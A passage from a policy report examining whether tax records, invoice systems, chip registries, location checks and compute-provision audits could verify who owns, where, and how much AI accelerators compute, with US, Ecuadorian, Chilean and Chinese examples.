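Of the three studies, Chile's is the closest match for a US purchase of accelerators. Both companies record the sale, but the tax office normally sees the documents only if it audits one of them. This arrangement protects better against false prices than against missing sales. If both companies left out the $375 million purchase used in earlier sections, the buyer would lose a deduction worth $78.75 million, but the seller could avoid the same amount of tax on its revenue. Their books would still match and their combined tax bill would be unchanged, so they would have no joint tax reason to omit the sale, but they might do so to keep the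 chips secret. A chipmaker as large as Nvidia would also have to deceive its investors and auditors, so a small reseller is probably the greater risk.

### What Ecuadorian firms did when the numbers didn't match

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines what happens when a tax authority finds a mismatch and asks the company to fix it. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority compared company tax returns with information from customers, banks, card companies and customs, then sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that seemed to have understated their revenue.

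In each of the three rounds, only 11% to 19% of firms filed a corrected return within the following months. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice included the authority's own revenue figure, but by only 36 cents when it didn't. Many firms seem to have admitted only what they thought the authority already knew.

The firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm with a $100,000 discrepancy would typically have added $93,000 of revenue and about $89,000 of costs, leaving less than $4,000 of extra profit to tax. Firms most often raised "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to check without a full audit.

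This matters for equipment because it is also a cost. If a government gets reports of a company's sales but not its costs, it can push the company to correct its revenue, but the company can still change its deductions. A compute verifier could have a similar problem if it had reports of chip purchases but not of resales or scrapping.

Carrillo and colleagues also found that 26% of company tax returns reported lower costs than outside sources had recorded. Some of these returns came from firms that owed no tax and had little reason to list every cost, but 5% of returns from firms that did owe tax had the same gap. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that some firms understate both revenue and costs to look smaller and avoid attention. Mistakes could explain some cases, but a verifier shouldn't assume that companies always report their purchases just because they can deduct them.

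The study compares the same firms before and after the notices, without a randomly chosen control group. Firms that got no notice rarely corrected old returns, so the notices probably caused the changes. The low response is harder to apply to the US, because Ecuador sent the notices by email, some never arrived, and the authority could legally prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice by hand.

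### The missing report from the seller

The IRS received more than four billion reports from employers, banks and others in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Its computers match many of them to tax returns. The IRS's *Compliance presence* reports that one matching programme closed 987,460 cases that year and added $5.9 billion in tax.

The IRS receives no general report when a company buys servers. Businesses report many payments for services and rent on Form 1099, but mostly not payments for goods or payments to corporations. The IRS therefore has no automatic way to notice if a company buys 10,000 accelerators but deducts the cost of 12,000, or deducts nothing.

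The 2010 health-care law would have filled part of this gap by requiring businesses to report payments for goods, and payments to corporations, once they paid a supplier $600 or more in a year. Businesses complained about the paperwork, and Congress repealed the rule in 2011 before it took effect. Buyers would have filed the reports, so the reports would have been better at exposing revenue that sellers left out than chips that buyers left out of their own records. They would also have listed only the supplier and the amount paid, not the number or type of chips.

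### How an examiner checks equipment

The IRS can find a false entry in an audit. When auditing a large company, the examiner typically starts by comparing the depreciation on the return with the fixed-asset register and asking for a list of the year's additions. The examiner usually checks the largest entries and a sample of the rest. For each entry checked, the company has to produce the invoice, proof of payment and evidence of when it put the equipment into service.

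A single entry of $375 million would stand out at most companies. The invoice should give the number and model of the servers, but the examiner is checking the deduction, so the audit file may record only that the company had documents to support the $375 million.

Sampling is a good way to find entries for equipment that a company never bought. If 5% of the entries in a large register are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling is much less reliable when only a few entries are false. Under the strictest proposal in the first section, monitoring would start at 16 accelerators, or two servers. If the entries for two of the 1,250 servers are false, a sample of 60 has only about a 9% chance of including either one.

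Sampling entries from the register can't reveal a server that the company left off it. To find one, an examiner has to start with payments, delivery notes or suppliers' invoices and look for the matching entries in the register. Financial auditors call this a test of completeness. Tax examiners have had some reason to make similar checks, because companies used to gain by recording equipment as repairs and deducting it at once. Now that companies can deduct the full cost of servers in the first year, examiners have much less reason to look.

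Tax authorities rarely visit sites to count equipment. IRS engineers sometimes visit buildings, particularly to check a cost segregation study, but the IRS has fewer engineers to send. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 LB&I Focus Guide* (2026) reports that the engineering programme in its large-business division shrank from 269 people in October 2024 to 165 a year later.

### Who gets audited

The most recent tax year for which the normal time limit on audits has passed is 2021. The Data Book gives these figures:

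| Type of taxpayer, tax year 2021 | Returns filed | Returns examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 512 | 184 | 35.9% |
| $5 billion to $20 billion | 932 | 172 | 18.5% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 2,973 | 168 | 5.7% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 2,448 | 57 | 2.3% |
| Partnerships of all sizes | 4.5 million | 5,248 | 0.1% |

The largest owners of accelerators are all in the top row, so the IRS has a reasonable chance of examining each of their returns. But the examination rate for this group has fallen from 62.5% for tax year 2018 to 29.1% for 2022 and 21.9% for 2023, although the IRS can still open more audits for the two later years. These rates count any examination of a return, including one in which nobody looks at the servers.

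The chance of an audit is much lower for the smaller cloud companies that might hold many of the chips missing from Epoch AI's ownership data. It may also be low for the partnerships that some developers use to buy chips. The IRS is more likely to audit a partnership with billions of dollars of servers than an ordinary one, but even the largest aren't certain to be audited. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2026) reports that the IRS was examining 82 of the largest US partnerships and had not finished most of these audits by December 2025. It also found that the IRS lacked the resources to consider every large partnership's return for audit.

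Staff cuts in 2025 made false records harder to catch. The IRS's large-business division lost 21% of its staff between October 2024 and October 2025, and the number of revenue agents there, who carry out the main audits, fell from 3,849 to 3,107. Brookings' *Compliance and enforcement* puts the loss of revenue agents across the whole IRS at more than 30%.

The IRS seems to have protected audits of the largest companies so far. It closed 281 audits of corporations with at least $20 billion of assets in fiscal year 2025, up from 250 the year before, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026). Examiners recommended an average of $30.6 million in extra tax per audit. But many of these audits must have begun before the cuts, and Morgan Lewis also describes a growing backlog.

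### Four years for a 90-day run

If the company in the earlier example begins a 90-day training run as soon as its servers start up in September 2025, the run ends in December, ten months before the IRS receives the return.

The audit could take years longer. The largest corporations generally had to file their 2021 returns by October 2022, yet 140 of the 184 audits of those returns were still open at the end of September 2025. For tax year 2018, 111 of 282 audits were still open about six years after the filing deadline. If the example's return follows the 2021 pattern, its audit will probably still be open in September 2029. By then, the servers could have done about 15 more runs of the same length.

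The examiner might check the servers early in the audit, and so could see the invoices long before the audit ends. More than 100 taxpayers have also agreed to earlier checks through the Compliance Assurance Process, in which the IRS works through tax questions with a company before it files. An examiner in that programme could ask about a large chip purchase in the year it happened. But the programme is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out.

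An ordinary audit could still support a penalty for a false declaration, but it would come far too late to prevent the model's release.

### Carbon credits without monitoring plans

The carbon capture credit in Section 45Q of the tax code is an example of a tax claim that depends on physical evidence held by another agency. It pays companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and store underground. Companies claiming the credit in the 2010s needed a monitoring plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that the gas would stay underground.

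In April 2020, TIGTA told Senator Robert Menendez that ten companies had claimed almost all of the credit, worth about $1 billion, between 2010 and 2019. About $894 million of this, or 87%, was claimed without an approved plan. The IRS had disallowed about $531 million by then.

Some companies without plans may have stored all of the gas and still failed to meet the monitoring rules. But without the plans, the government had no approved way to check, and it accepted many of the claims at first. Comparing the claims with the plans should have been easy, since there were only ten large claimants and the EPA knew which sites had plans. IRS audits eventually caught much of the problem, but by then some companies had been claiming the credit for years.

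The Treasury tightened the rules in January 2021. Companies that inject carbon dioxide to extract oil can now follow an international standard instead of getting an EPA plan, but an independent engineer or geologist has to certify the storage. Companies may also have to repay credits if the gas leaks. The claim form now includes a field for the site's EPA reporting number, so an examiner can find the matching record more easily.

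This check still depends on the EPA continuing to collect the data. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most types of site, including those that store carbon dioxide. In December the IRS announced that if the EPA's reporting system hadn't opened by June 2026, companies making claims for 2025 could prepare the same report themselves and have an independent engineer or geologist certify it.

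The 20% AI-use test in Senator Warner's bill could have the same weakness as the early carbon credits, because the IRS might not have a reliable physical record to check claims against.

### When the paper is right and the servers are gone

Documents can look sound and still be wrong about where equipment is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten ways to check that exported chips stay with permitted users in permitted places. They give export document checks a low rating for effectiveness and on-site inspections a high one. Companies can forge documents or hide behind complicated ownership structures, so Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work only against less sophisticated offenders.

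Inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The indictment alleges that dummy servers were staged for inspectors in place of equipment that had already left. Tax records could not solve this problem, since a server's invoice is still genuine after the server has gone.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering with its labels. A tax examiner would rarely have reason to do either, because a company that really bought the servers and put them into service can still be entitled to the deduction. But inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips that should be at a site to tell whether any are missing, and purchase records could help them check that list.

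## Who may see tax records, and can they cross borders?

The IRS generally can't give purchase records to an inspector who wants to check a site against them. Section 6103 of the *Internal Revenue Code* makes returns and "return information" confidential unless the code itself allows a disclosure. Return information includes a company's assets, its deductions and whether the IRS is examining it. The definition covers depreciation forms and any workpapers and invoices that an examiner collects in an audit.

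Unlawful disclosure is a felony under section 7213, with up to five years in prison. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, to the full five years for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. IRS employees also commit a crime if they merely look up a return without authority.

These rules bind the IRS and those who get information from it, but not the company itself. The IRS must keep its copy of the invoice for 10,000 accelerators confidential, but a regulator with the power to demand business records could ask the company for the original. The regulator would then have the same facts about the purchase, but it could not check whether the company had told the IRS the same thing, which is the main reason to want the tax file.

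### Which exception could a regulator use?

None of the exceptions in section 6103 mentions AI or computing power. The most relevant ones are:

| Who might ask | What they could get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator with the company's consent | A copy of the return, direct from the IRS | The company can refuse |
| State tax agency | Federal returns | Only for state tax |
| Chair of a congressional tax committee | Any return | Closed session, unless the taxpayer consents |
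| The President | The return of a named taxpayer | Personally signed request, reported to Congress |
| Federal criminal investigators | A suspect's return | A judge's order |
| Intelligence agencies | Some return information | Terrorism only |
| Customs | Return information on importers | Only for checking and collecting import duties |
| Census Bureau | Some corporate tax data | Only for statistics |

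Taxpayer consent is the most practical way for an AI regulator to get tax records. Mortgage lenders already use it to check borrowers' stated income. A law could make consent a condition of a licence to train large models. The IRS would send the records directly to the regulator, so the company couldn't alter them. But the regulator would also need the invoices to count accelerators.

California's tax agency can get federal returns, but it can't pass them to the officials who enforce the state's AI law. Customs can't use its exception to tax confidentiality to trace chips for security reasons. The Census Bureau can't give a company's tax data to the office that controls chip exports, even though both are part of the Commerce Department.

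An export-control investigator would normally need a court order to see tax records. For a return, or anything else the taxpayer gave the IRS, a judge must find reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific federal crime and that the information may be relevant. The investigator must also show that the information isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Deliberately breaking export controls is a federal crime, so an investigator could use this process against a reseller already under suspicion, but not to find out which resellers to suspect. A breach of a civil rule, such as California's disclosure requirements, would not qualify.

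The rules are looser for information that came from someone other than the taxpayer. If an examiner auditing the buyer got an invoice from the supplier, criminal investigators could probably obtain it with a written request. They would need a judge's order for the buyer's own copy in the same audit file. The IRS can also volunteer third-party information if it may be evidence of a federal crime.

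The confidentiality rules have no general exception for national security. The IRS can warn law enforcement about an imminent danger of death or injury, but an undeclared training run would rarely meet that test. The President has wider power, and can name any taxpayer and designate White House staff to receive the return. That power is politically sensitive. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress wrote the rules in 1976, after Watergate and White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list".

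Only a committee's chair can request the returns, so Senator Warren and her colleagues had to ask the large cloud companies about their deductions by letter. Adding other exceptions would need an act of Congress, but in a study that followed the 1998 IRS reform law, staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation recommended repealing some of the existing ones.

### The dispute over immigration data

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under the exception for criminal investigations. ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

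The law requires each request to include the taxpayer's address, partly on the assumption that investigators already know whom they are investigating. The IRS matched about 90% of the disclosed records by name and taxpayer number, without comparing the addresses. The address field in ICE's file only needed to contain a five- or nine-digit number. The IRS later admitted that some entries were incomplete, including ones that read "Unknown Address", and estimated that this affected less than 5% of the people whose addresses it had disclosed.

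Courts have treated the agreement and its use differently. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to block the agreement itself. It held that investigators could request addresses without a judge's order because, for this purpose, a taxpayer's identity, including the address, doesn't legally count as information supplied by the taxpayer.

On 8 September another panel of the same court upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had actually used, partly because of the missing addresses. The other reason was that the law allows disclosure only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, and the government had said that a single ICE employee received all the responses. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with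 immigration authorities, court rules*).

A judge in Massachusetts had already barred ICE from using the addresses it received. The government appealed, arguing that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers lack standing to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). At the October hearing, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's returns (Law360, *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*).

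These rulings leave an AI regulator in a weak position. Even the February decision, which favoured the government, depended on a special rule for names and addresses. Equipment deductions have no such rule, so investigators would still need a judge's order to see them. The September decision also makes bulk searches harder. The court required a named suspect and a particular investigation, and a regulator scanning every corporate return for large equipment purchases would have neither.

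### Would sharing make the records worse?

The usual objection to using tax records for other purposes is that people will stop being honest with the tax office. Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems* warns that undocumented immigrants may stop filing or move to jobs where employers don't report their wages. Bloomberg Government's *IRS to Lose Billions in Revenue If Migrants Stop Filing Taxes* (2025) reports that the Yale Budget Lab projected the government would lose $313 billion in revenue over ten years. The estimates ranged from $147 billion to $479 billion because nobody knew how workers and employers would react (Fortune, 2025).

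There is some evidence of an effect. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that immigrants had become much less willing to file tax returns. A tax preparer in Maryland and Virginia said that 30% to 40% of his clients hadn't filed, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Could Cost Up to $479bn in Lost Taxes*. But he also blamed the loss of a child tax credit, and there were no official figures for the effect on revenue.

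The effect of data sharing on tax filing is hard to separate from the effect of a general fear of deportation. An expert quoted in Axios' *The fiscal hit from the IRS sharing immigration information* (2025) said that this fear had risen independently of what the IRS was doing. In 2017, eight years before the agreement, tax services in the San Francisco area reported that filing had dropped about 20% among people who used taxpayer numbers issued by the IRS instead of Social Security numbers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2017). Brookings notes that ICE has said it didn't use the shared addresses to deport anyone, so if sharing did reduce filing, people were probably reacting to what ICE might do with the data.

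Large companies are unlikely to react in the same way. An AI developer with auditors, lenders and shareholders can't easily stop filing, and it would lose its deductions if it did. Congress has also opened tax records to some other users, such as child-support agencies, so a narrow exception to tax confidentiality for large owners of computing hardware would have some precedent.

Companies could still reduce the detail they provide. If an AI regulator could read the research credit form, a developer might stop claiming the credit for a sensitive project, or spread the project's rent across several components. It might also describe $375 million of accelerators only as "equipment" in its asset register. Its total deductions would still be correct, but the regulator would lose the details it wanted. Asking the company for invoices under a separate AI law would avoid some of this, because the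 tax rules would then be used only for tax.

### One asset figure per country

Countries already exchange some tax records. Under a typical tax treaty, one tax office can ask another for information relevant to a tax case. Section 6103 allows the IRS to answer, subject to the treaty's terms, which normally let only tax officials and courts see the information. A foreign AI agency couldn't use these treaties to ask about training runs.

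Tax offices exchange country-by-country reports automatically. These reports cover multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million ($850 million under the US rules) and help tax offices see whether a group's profits match its real activity in each country. For each country, a group gives its revenue, profit, tax, number of employees and a few other totals, including the value of its tangible assets other than cash. A US group files the report on Form 8975 with its tax return.

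The IRS sends the whole report to each country where the group has a business and the US has an exchange agreement. An Irish tax official may therefore see a total for an American group's assets in the US as well as in Ireland. But the figure is a depreciated value that combines servers with land, buildings and other equipment.

Suppose a US group buys the 10,000 accelerators for $375 million through a foreign subsidiary and spends another $120 million on the site. It depreciates the servers over six years and the site over 20, both in equal yearly amounts down to zero. The country's asset figure would fall from $495 million at the start to $290 million after three years and $84 million after six, a drop of 83%, even if every accelerator were still running.

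The figure would be most useful in a country where the group had little equipment before. A jump from $20 million to $515 million would be a good reason to ask what the group had built. In the US, where a large cloud company may have hundreds of billions of dollars of assets, the same increase would be hard to notice. The report also assigns assets to the country where the subsidiary is taxed, which may not be where the servers are.

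Tax offices have 15 months after the end of the year to exchange reports, so a report for 2025 could arrive as late as March 2027. The receiving tax office may use it to assess tax risks and compile economic statistics. Giving the report to an AI regulator would break the agreement, and the US could then stop sending reports.

Some of these figures are becoming public, so a verifier could read them without anyone's permission. The European Union's public version leaves out tangible assets, but Australia's includes them. Australia's rules apply to groups with at least A$1 billion of global revenue and A$10 million of Australian income. These groups must publish separate figures for Australia and about 40 listed places, including Singapore and Hong Kong, but they can combine most other countries, including the US. Groups that use the calendar year must publish their first reports by the end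 of December 2026.

### What the global minimum tax adds

The global minimum tax gives multinational groups a reason to state where their equipment is. It aims to make groups with at least €750 million of revenue pay at least 15% on their profits in each country, and a government can collect a top-up if they pay less. But the rules exempt some profit based on a group's payroll and tangible assets in the country. For 2026 the exempt amount for assets is 7.4% of their average depreciated value, and the rate will fall to 5% by 2033.

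If the foreign site were in a country with no corporate tax, the group could exempt $25.4 million of profit from top-up tax in the servers' first full year, based on their average value of about $344 million. This would save up to $3.8 million in tax. To claim the exemption, the group would have to calculate the value of its equipment in that country, and auditors could ask for the asset list behind the calculation.

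That is better evidence of location than a country-by-country report, but it doesn't separate accelerators from buildings. A group can also decline the relief, and has no reason to claim it where it already pays tax at 15% or more. Because a higher asset value means less tax, a group filing false figures would be more likely to overstate its equipment than to hide it.

Large American groups now have fewer of these calculations to make. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement, which exempts US-based groups, for financial years from 2026, from the two main rules that let one country collect top-up tax on profits earned in another. Other countries can still charge a top-up on profits earned within their own borders, so they may need figures for an American group's local equipment. They have much less reason to ask about its equipment in the US, where most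 of its accelerators are likely to be.

### China's matched invoices

China's tax authority has far better purchase data than the IRS. As in Chile, a company can deduct the value-added tax (VAT) on its purchases only if it has an official invoice (in China, a fapiao). Since December 2024, sellers across the country have been able to issue fully electronic invoices through the tax authority's platform. The platform gives each invoice a unique number and makes the invoice available to the buyer's tax account.

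An invoice has fields for the seller, the buyer, the type of goods, the model, the quantity and the unit price. An invoice for 1,250 servers could contain nearly everything missing from the American depreciation form, and the tax authority would have it on the day of the sale.

The buyer has a strong reason to insist on the invoice. At China's 13% rate, the VAT on $375 million of servers would be $48.75 million. With the invoice, the buyer could normally subtract this from the VAT on its own sales. It would also generally need the invoice to support its income tax deduction, which would save it another $93.75 million at the standard 25% rate.

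As with US income tax, the buyer and seller could both omit the sale without changing their combined VAT bill. But a seller that had bought the chips with invoices would then appear to still have thousands of them in stock. The tax authority could look for such gaps by subtracting each dealer's recorded sales from its recorded purchases. A compute verifier would want to do the same calculation for accelerators.

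This wouldn't work well for smuggled chips, because the first dealer in the country may have no genuine invoice to start the chain. Sellers can also describe accelerators vaguely on invoices, and Chinese criminals have long sold invoices for transactions that never took place. As in the US, an invoice for rented computing power might not name any hardware.

### Checking a government with its own records

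*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative verification, in which a state helps to show that it is complying. It argues that unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but not reliably what the computers do. Tax records would normally count as cooperative verification.

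The value of the records as evidence depends on who might be cheating. If Beijing wanted to keep an agreement and a Chinese company was hiding chips from it, the invoice database could help a foreign inspector as well as the tax authority. If the government was hiding the chips, it could delete both the buyer's and the seller's entries, because it controls the platform. It could also tell a state laboratory to buy outside the system, and refund any tax. Matching the entries would then give outsiders almost no protection, because it only guards against cheating by companies. China would face the same problem if it had to rely on American tax files.

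*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes this lack of trust. Its plan gives special weight to independent checks by the US and China, and would locate chips by combining supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, among other sources. Tax records could be compared with all of these. If an exporter's records showed 50,000 accelerators sent to a country whose invoices covered only 40,000, the foreign verifier could ask about the other 10,000. Chips made and sold inside the country would have no export records to compare with the invoices.

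A government could also make it harder to change its records unnoticed. Each month it could give the other side a cryptographic hash of its invoice database, a short code that reveals nothing about the invoices but would no longer match the database if anyone changed one. Inspectors who later found 10,000 accelerators at a site could ask for the invoice and check that it was in the database when the government sent the code. This would expose an invoice invented after the inspection, but not a purchase that was never invoiced. The US has no national invoice database to use for this.

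## Would a chip registry or a compute audit do the job better?

Congress could create part of such a database by adding to tax law, or it could instead set up a separate system for tracking chips and computing.

### Four additions to tax law

A chip schedule attached to the depreciation form could list the model, serial number and site of each accelerator. It would have to cover every accelerator the company still held, including those in fully written-off servers, which drop out of later federal depreciation calculations. The running example would need 10,000 rows, one for each accelerator. Most large owners probably already have this information in the systems they use to find and repair machines, so the main work would be updating the site when a machine moves. The schedule would still rely on the owner's own reporting.

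The IRS could check that list against reports from sellers. Stockbrokers already report what their customers' shares cost and sold for. A similar form for large accelerator sales could identify the buyer and list the model, quantity and serial numbers. The rule that Congress repealed in 2011 would have applied to suppliers paid as little as $600 a year. The accelerator form could start at $600,000, which is about the price of 16 accelerators, the number at which the strictest treaty proposal would begin monitoring.

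The seller's report would work best for sales by the big chipmakers and server makers. Avellar and Grunewald note that only a few major distributors handle AI chips, but they sell through many smaller resellers worldwide. Chips a company designs for itself, such as Google's TPUs, never go through an ordinary sale, so the manufacturer would have to report them.

Congress could also require owners to name the main user of chips they lease or rent out, but a rule that defined "main" as more than half of the year's capacity could miss very large users. One customer of the cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators used 40,000 of them from March to May, which was only 10% of the provider's capacity for the year. At the speed given in the first section and 40% utilisation, that customer could have done about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. A better rule would require owners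 to name any customer that used more than about 7 million accelerator-hours, enough to reach the European threshold.

The last addition would be a legal way to share tax records with the verifier, either through a new exception to tax confidentiality or by making the taxpayer's consent a condition of a licence.

| Addition | Claims it would support | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip schedule | Exists, owner, place | Owners keep a current list of chips and sites |
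| Seller's report | Exists, owner | Sellers file a form for each large sale |
| Naming large users | User | Cloud providers disclose their customers |
| Legal route to the verifier | None by itself | Tax confidentiality becomes weaker |

None of these would prove what the chips computed. The IRS would also collect serial numbers and customer names that it mostly doesn't need to calculate tax, and its examiners would have to learn to check them.

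### A registry from factory to scrapping

A chip registry would keep one record for each accelerator throughout its life. The chipmaker would open the record with the model and serial number, and the server maker would add which server holds the chip. The seller and buyer would both confirm each sale. The owner would enter the chip's site before switching it on and update the site after every move. The owner would close the record when the chip failed or was scrapped, with evidence such as a recycler's receipt.

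The US has only parts of a chip registry. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, gets chip quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many are at a site now. BIS doesn't require most companies to keep inventory logs, but foreign data centres in one pre-approval programme must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

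Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners, partly so that it can select chips at random for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a selected chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check it and return it. If 2,000 of a company's 10,000 chips had gone to another country, a random selection of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. These inspections are therefore good evidence of which country the chips are in. They are poor evidence of which building the chips are in, because a company could keep the 2,000 chips at an undeclared site an hour's drive away and still deliver any that were selected on time.

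Somebody also has to be responsible for the record when chips change hands. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body should know each chip's intended location, even after several sales. This body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can remotely check a chip's registered location by timing messages. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the area.

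According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. That is very little compared with the price of the chips.

This method works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. Owners may also be able to distort the timings. CSET still considers it the most practical approach when inspectors follow up on the results, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. For a compute verifier, the larger limitation is that a chip's response is the same whether it is training a model or serving customers.

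The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location checking for exported chips. The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism could be signal timing or periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that an owner who expects an inspection has time to prepare.

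The chip industry has opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives never put this in writing.

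By early December, the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed, but Congress had not yet released the final text. Even if it passes, the March version would not help locate chips that stay in the US.

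### Auditing what cloud providers supply

A compute-provision audit adds up how much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the provider collects its bills and its logs of which customer had which machines. It then applies the formula from the first section to each customer, checks that the total matches the accelerator-hours it billed, and reports the results twice a year. If it can't measure utilisation, it can assume a standard figure or estimate one from power use.

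The assumed utilisation rate can decide whether a customer exceeds the threshold. The customer with 40,000 accelerators from March to May would have done about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but 9.5 × 10^25 at 30%, just below California's threshold. A customer could also use several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

They rate how reliably each method would catch a violation:

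| Method | Rating | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Low | Owner, place |
| Compute-provision audits | Medium | User, amount of computation |
| Random return requests | High | Exists, place |
| Location by signal delay | High | Place |

"Low" means that an opponent with moderate resources could defeat the method alone, and "medium" means that a sophisticated opponent could. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from tests. A compute audit is the only method in the table that comes close to verifying the fifth claim, about computation, so a verifier might prefer it to a method with a higher rating.

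The audit can miss a provider's own use of its chips. A provider with 100,000 accelerators has 438 million accelerator-hours available in half a year. If its bills cover 338 million, the other 100 million could be idle time, repairs or the provider's own training run of up to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. An auditor who only compared customer logs with bills wouldn't notice the unbilled hours. The auditor also needs a count of the provider's chips, which a registry or purchase records could supply.

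### The November 2026 licence rule

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives some data centres a reason to track who uses their chips. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about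 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.

To stay below the threshold, an operator has to know who ultimately owns its customers and how much capacity it gives them, which would help with the fourth claim, about the user. But the threshold limits capacity at any moment, not total computation. At the speed given in the first section and 40% utilisation, 750 chips running continuously would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year without the operator needing a licence under this provision. H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could reach that total in about half the time.

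Data centres that were already supplying such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule could still change, because the public can comment on it until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way of adding sites together to be among the main issues.

### When the declared computation isn't the real one

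Compute accounting goes further than an audit of bills because it is meant to explain everything a set of chips did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described, that this work accounts for all the use of known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres.

Suppose the owner of the 10,000 accelerators declares that they served customers for 90 days. The logs list 21.6 million accelerator-hours of customer service, which is exactly what the chips could provide in that time. But the owner wrote the description of the work, so the total would match even if the chips had been training a model.

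Estimates of compute use would also be imprecise even if the owner were honest. If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, the high and low estimates for the 90 days differ by 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold.

Baker and colleagues suggest putting sensors such as power meters on the chips to estimate the total computation. A separate, physically secure set of chips would then re-run part of the declared work to check that the results match. Other options are devices that record the data passing between chips, and security features inside the chips that log what they do. Each would give much better evidence of computation than any tax record.

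However, most of this isn't ready, because researchers still need better ways to predict how much power a workload should use and to spot code written to fool the re-run. Running the same model twice can also give slightly different outputs, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the declaration was false. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to hide something.

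Their methods also apply to thousands of chips running for months. They aren't meant for a rule that starts at 16 accelerators.

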